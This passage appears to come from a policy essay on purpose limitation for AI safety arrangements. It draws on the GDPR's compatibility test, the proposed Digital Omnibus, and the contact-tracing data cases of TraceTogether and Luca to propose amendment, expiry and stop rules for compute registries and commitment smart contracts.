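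An organisation can skip this test if the person consents to the new use, or if a law authorises it and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect aims such as public security or the investigation of crime. It can also skip the test for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, which the GDPR presumes are compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. An organisation that collected data directly from someone must normally tell that person about a new purpose before using the data for it.

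The EU's data protection authorities had wanted a stricter rule. In 2013 their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, argued that an organisation shouldn't be able to justify an incompatible use of data by finding a new legal ground for it. It asked legislators to delete a broad exception from the draft GDPR and to adopt a list of factors for judging compatibility. The final law includes the list, but an organisation doesn't have to apply it when the new use is based on consent or a suitable law.

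Since 2025, lawmakers have made or proposed further exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the Act sets out conditions that reduce the need to assess compatibility case by case. Under the Act's part on *Data protection and privacy*, compatibility alone doesn't make processing lawful.

The GDPR now says that further processing for research shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. Under the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, it would count as compatible regardless of the compatibility factors in Article 6(4) (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this weakens purpose limitation, particularly because the proposal also widens the definition of scientific research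 and could let in commercial AI development. The EU's data protection authorities support skipping the Article 6(4) test for research, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The new presumption may therefore change little by itself, and the greater risk is that the wider definition will let more companies call their work research.

In February, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, kept the presumption but required research to respect purpose limitation and use safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* describes a new article in that text under which processing personal data for AI would generally be lawful. Critics object that the article would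 approve a technology regardless of what it is used for. The European Parliament had not adopted a position as of October, so these changes are still proposals.

### A compute registry whose members want to plan capacity

Suppose AI developers set up a registry to help an inspector find dangerous training runs. Each developer reports its planned runs and the chips it has or has on order, so that the inspector can notice undeclared runs. A year later, the developers ask to see one another's entries to help them plan capacity, because chips and electricity connections take a long time to arrive and nobody wants to pay for an idle data centre.

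In the earlier market with two firms, where the price is 100 − Q, each firm earns 1,250 if both stop at 25 units. A firm that secretly expands to 37.5 while its rival stays at 25 earns 1,406. Suppose instead that the rival sees the order in the registry and can build just as quickly. If one firm orders *q* units, the other does best by supplying (100 − *q*)/2, which is also the resulting price. The expanding firm then earns *q*(100 − *q*)/2, which is never more than the 1,250 it already earns by staying at 25. Neither firm gains by expanding when its rival can see the order and respond, so the device doesn't need to penalise anyone.

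The GDPR doesn't apply to these records, because figures about companies are not personal data, but a reviewer could borrow its test.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | What the members could argue | What someone acting for customers could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both concern how much computing power developers will use | The inspector looks for dangerous runs, while the members want to decide how much to sell |
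| Context | The members supplied the entries themselves | They supplied them to an inspector, not to their rivals |
| Nature of the data | The entries contain nothing private about anybody | Competitors normally hide their chip orders from each other |
| Consequences for those the data describe | The members all benefit | Customers' surplus may fall from 2,222 to 1,250 |
| Safeguards | The registry could show only the industry total | With so few members, a total still shows whether somebody is expanding |

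A reviewer who applied the factors literally would probably approve the members' request. The GDPR counts the consequences for the people whom the data describe, and the nearest equivalent here is the developers. The members could also skip the test altogether, since they all consent. To make the test useful for a safety device, a designer has to count the consequences for outsiders and remove the exception for members' consent, and the request then fails.

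A narrower request might still pass. An electricity grid operator has a good reason to know how much power data centres in a region will need in three years. The inspector could give the operator a regional forecast, on condition that the members never see it.

### Promises and designs in contact tracing

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments introduced systems that recorded whom people had met or where they had been, so health officials could warn those at risk. Some relied on a promise not to use the data for anything else, while others never gathered it in one place.

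Singapore introduced TraceTogether in March 2020. The phone app, and later a small token, used Bluetooth to record nearby devices. Once a user uploaded the records, the government could link them to people. On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period", according to MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*.

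However, Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already allowed the police to obtain any data for a criminal investigation. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told Parliament on 4 January 2021 that this included TraceTogether data (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day Balakrishnan said he had misspoken. On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law restricting police use to serious offences (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). The government introduced an urgent bill on 1 February, and Parliament passed it the next day. The law permits police use for seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism.

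By then more than 84% of the population had the app or a token (Malay Mail, 2021), and many had presumably joined under the earlier assurance. In the debate on the bill, the opposition Workers' Party (2021) pointed out that several ministers had given such assurances since at least mid-2020, and asked why nobody in the government had corrected them.

None of this required a change to TraceTogether. Balakrishnan's promise was wrong when he made it, because an older and broader power already covered the data. The new law limited the police more than the general code had, but it also wrote into law a use that he had ruled out. Anyone who promises that a compute registry will serve only safety should first check which police, tax, security and court powers could apply to its data.

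German police obtained data from a Covid contact-tracing app even though infection-control law prohibited using it for anything except contact tracing. The Luca app logged a visitor's name, address, phone number and time at a venue so that health departments could trace infections. On 29 November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. Murphy (2022), in *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, reports that, at the police's request, the local health department simulated an infection at the restaurant. That gave the police access to the guests' details, and they contacted 21 people.

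Prosecutors apologised to the guests, according to IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022). DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that politicians feared the case would help protest groups that opposed all pandemic restrictions.

Luca relied on the health department to release records only after a real infection, but the department made up an infection. An inspector with emergency access to developers' records could likewise make up an emergency. A second body should therefore confirm that each emergency is real before the inspector opens the records.

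A group of European researchers proposed a different approach, called DP-3T (Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), in April 2020. Apple and Google announced a similar system for their phones the same month. In the Apple-Google version, each phone creates a new random key every day and uses it to generate identifiers, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth and changes every few minutes. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive. A person who tests positive can upload their daily keys. Every other phone downloads those keys, regenerates the identifiers from them and checks for matches among the identifiers it has stored. The central server receives the keys of people who tested positive, but no record of who met whom.

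Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used the Apple-Google system, so both approaches were available when the man fell in Mainz. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) notes that the police couldn't have misused the Apple-Google system in the same way, because it doesn't track locations. The comparison is a little unfair to Luca, which had to tell health departments who had been at a venue. Officials who use the decentralised Apple-Google system don't get that information, so they can't telephone the people at risk or see where an outbreak began.

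Design doesn't guarantee a fixed purpose either. Apple and Google control the phones' software and could change what it records, and the police can still examine a phone they have seized. But changing the system would require an update to millions of phones, whereas the Mainz police needed only a cooperative health department. The closest equivalent for a safety device is the sealed meter described earlier, which compares each training run with the limit and reports only whether the run stayed within it. A registry of chip orders will always depend partly on a promise not to use its data for other purposes.

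### How purposes drift

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier consider the GDPR's purpose limitation "rather toothless" in practice, and give several reasons in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024). Organisations assess the compatibility of a new use themselves. They can avoid the assessment by obtaining consent, even from people with little real choice, such as insurance applicants. Over time, they tend to neglect the risks of later uses, and after the data have gone through many hands nobody can trace the original purpose. Anonymising data can also take them outside the GDPR.

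Funta and Kohlenz (2026) see the GDPR's conditions for changing a purpose as narrow. That may be a fair reading of the text, since Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are mostly concerned with how organisations apply it. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier make a legal and ethical argument, and don't measure how often organisations abuse those conditions.

A safety device could drift in much the same way. Suppose its members make four changes over several years:

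1. The device checks the size of declared training runs.
2. It also counts each developer's training chips, in order to notice undeclared runs.
3. It adds the chips that serve customers, because a developer could switch them to training.
4. It shares forecasts of all these chips, so that members don't build more than they need.

Each change resembles the one before, and the first three have a plausible safety reason, but by the end the members can see each other's future output. A reviewer who compared each request only with the previous version might approve all of them. Article 6(4) avoids this mistake in principle, because the comparison is with the purpose for which the organisation initially collected the data. A device's reviewer should do the same and keep the original purpose at the top of every amendment request, since the people who wrote it may have left.

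Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation to AI models. In their example, a hospital trains a model to detect depression from voice recordings, using data that patients volunteered to improve psychiatry. An insurer then obtains the model and uses it to assess people who call its telephone line. These callers may be harmed even though they never gave the hospital any data. The GDPR doesn't restrict the transfer because the model contains no identifiable patient data.

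Under the proposed rule, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anybody who trained or reused a model would have to assess its possible later uses, including unintended ones, and register the model in a public database if any of those uses were high-risk. The authority running the database could also refuse to let them publish the model for download and require hosted access, in which users send requests to a model that stays on its creator's computers. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) said in a June talk that the reuse of trained models was still outside both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act.

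The proposal is useful for a safety device because it protects people who have no connection to the data. Someone who proposes a new measurement for the device could be required to list the ways a cartel might use it, even if nobody intends such use. A public authority could also run the device and let developers submit terms to it, which would be roughly equivalent to hosted access. Developers could still copy the published software and remove its restrictions, but the copy wouldn't give them inspectors or the legal right to enter a rival's data centre. Inspectors should therefore accept instructions only from the registered version of the device.

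### Differences between personal data and commitments

In data protection, the person described by the data usually has an interest in objecting to a wider use of it. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent, complain to an authority and claim compensation. These rights wouldn't help much with a safety device, because the developers may all want the wider use, and the customers who would pay for it aren't party to the arrangement. Those customers may never learn of it, since someone who pays 50 for something that would have cost 33 sees only the price they paid, so somebody has to represent them before the change takes effect.

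Commitments have one advantage over data in that they can end. The GDPR requires an organisation that has published personal data to take reasonable steps to tell other holders when someone is entitled to have them erased. The steps need only be reasonable because nobody can guarantee that every copy will disappear. When a commitment expires, though, the deposit goes back to its owner and no longer enforces anything. A mistaken limit can therefore do harm for a year and then stop. But if the device shows developers their rivals' chip orders, they will still know about those orders after the programme ends, so a designer can take more risks with temporary terms than with temporary disclosures.

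A term's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. A reviewer can judge the purpose of data from their use, as when a log shows that the police requested a list of restaurant guests, but the meaning of a market term depends on its effect. If AI becomes more useful and the price customers would pay rises from 60 − Q to 100 − Q, the earlier cap of 25 units goes from having no effect to producing the monopoly price. A reviewer who looks only at amendments would miss this change.

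### Rules for amending a safety device

Smart contracts can protect against some kinds of drift, because their code normally stays fixed once it is on a blockchain. But programmers often want to correct mistakes, so they put a second contract, called a proxy, in front of the main one. Users send requests to the proxy, which forwards them to whichever main contract an administrator has chosen. The administrator can replace the rules while the proxy looks the same from outside. Before relying on fixed code, a reviewer should check for a proxy and find out who controls it.

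Some of a safety device's hazard tests will turn out to be faulty and new dangers will appear, so it would be better to freeze the list of permitted changes than to freeze all of the code. Riskier changes should be harder to make. The periods in this table are only suggestions.

| Change | Who has to agree | Notice before it takes effect | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a faulty hazard test | Safety authority | 7 days | With the term that uses the test |
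| Emergency limit on a new danger | Safety authority | None | After 30 days |
| New template for a safety term | Safety and competition authorities | 90 days | After 12 months |
| New kind of measurement, or a new recipient of data | Both authorities, after hearing customers | 180 days | After 12 months |
| Any field for a price, sale, customer or territory | Nobody can make this change | – | – |

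Members who wanted to add a price field would have to build a new device and persuade everyone to move their deposits and inspectors to it. They could still do that, but everyone would know. Changes to controls built into chips should follow the same rules.

Notice of an amendment gives people outside the agreement time to object, but it helps only if they can understand the change. The authority should publish the new text, the reason for it and a plain description of who will learn what. This would also help avoid a mistake like Singapore's, where a published law already granted the power but ministers kept giving assurances that contradicted it. Once an amendment is in force, a public log could record how many times each authority had used it, without revealing any developer's data.

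The emergency row is the easiest to abuse. Developers who want a pause in competition could report a new danger every month and obtain one 30-day limit after another. The safety authority should therefore be unable to renew an emergency limit, or to impose another on the same subject, until both authorities have carried out a full review. If the danger is real and the limit expires before the review ends, a government could issue its own order to cover the interval.

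Expiry dates give reviewers a chance to catch mistakes missed in the original review, and to check the effect of a cap after demand has grown. Suppose a market term has a 10% chance of slipping past a review. Without an expiry date, a term that slips through stays in force indefinitely. With yearly renewal, and if mistakes in different reviews are independent, the chance that a market term passes the first review and two renewals, and so is still in force in the third year, is 0.1%. The same reviewers would probably repeat their mistakes, so different people should carry out at least some of the renewals. The authorities should also decide on renewal themselves, so that no developer can threaten to refuse it.

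The rule about consent departs furthest from the GDPR, because it takes the decision away from the people who supplied the data. The consenting body shouldn't profit from the change or want the data for itself. The Singaporean government made no money from TraceTogether, but it was responsible for solving crimes as well as tracing infections. Similarly, a government that wants its national AI companies to stay ahead may want to see what foreign developers have ordered. No public body is completely free of such interests, but if both a safety authority and a competition authority must agree, at least one of them has a professional reason to look for market effects.

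### The EU's rule on stopping smart contracts

A device that nobody can change may keep punishing people after something has gone wrong. Article 36 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, addresses this problem for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, the contracts need access controls, an archive of their code and transactions, a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, and terms consistent with the underlying agreement. The vendor must declare that the application conforms. If there is no vendor, whoever deploys smart contracts for others as a business must do so.

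Article 36 normally wouldn't cover a deposit that enforces a capability limit, because the deposit doesn't carry out a data-sharing agreement. It might cover a contract that automatically released a developer's compute records to an inspector.

Before the Data Act became law, the blockchain industry objected that the rule was unworkable on public blockchains, which have no central actor who could apply it (CoinDesk, 2023). The Commission replied that the law wouldn't put an end to existing smart contracts. The Digital Omnibus would remove the requirements, and the Frankfurt School (2026) supports this because it considers them impracticable. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal slightly differently, as replacing the requirements with compliance through harmonised technical standards. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final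 text, Article 36 remains in force.

The industry's objection is a good one for contracts that nobody owns, but much weaker for a safety pact. The pact's members and inspectors are known, and its designer can write a stop function into the contract and name who may use it. A harder problem is that the stop function weakens the commitment. If a developer can exceed the limit, have the contract stopped and get its deposit back, its rivals have no reason to rely on the deposit.

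How much a stop weakens the deterrent depends largely on what happens to the deposits. Suppose a developer owes a penalty of 10 and someone stops the contract for three months. If the stop returns all deposits, the developer loses nothing. If it freezes them and the penalty is collected afterwards, the developer still loses 10. At a monthly discount factor of 0.98, that is worth about 9.4 today, so the stop hardly weakens the deterrent. The limit should also stay in force while the deposits are frozen, unless the limit itself is faulty, because developers could otherwise use the three months to race.

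The members shouldn't hold the switch, but a single official could be bribed or unavailable in an emergency. One answer is to give keys to three independent bodies and require any two to agree. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a stop, the chance that at least two do so is 2.8%. If each has a 10% chance of failing to respond when a stop is needed, the chance that too few respond is also 2.8%. A single keyholder would fail 10% of the time in either case. The 2.8% figures assume that the bodies fail independently, which they might not if all three report to the same minister.
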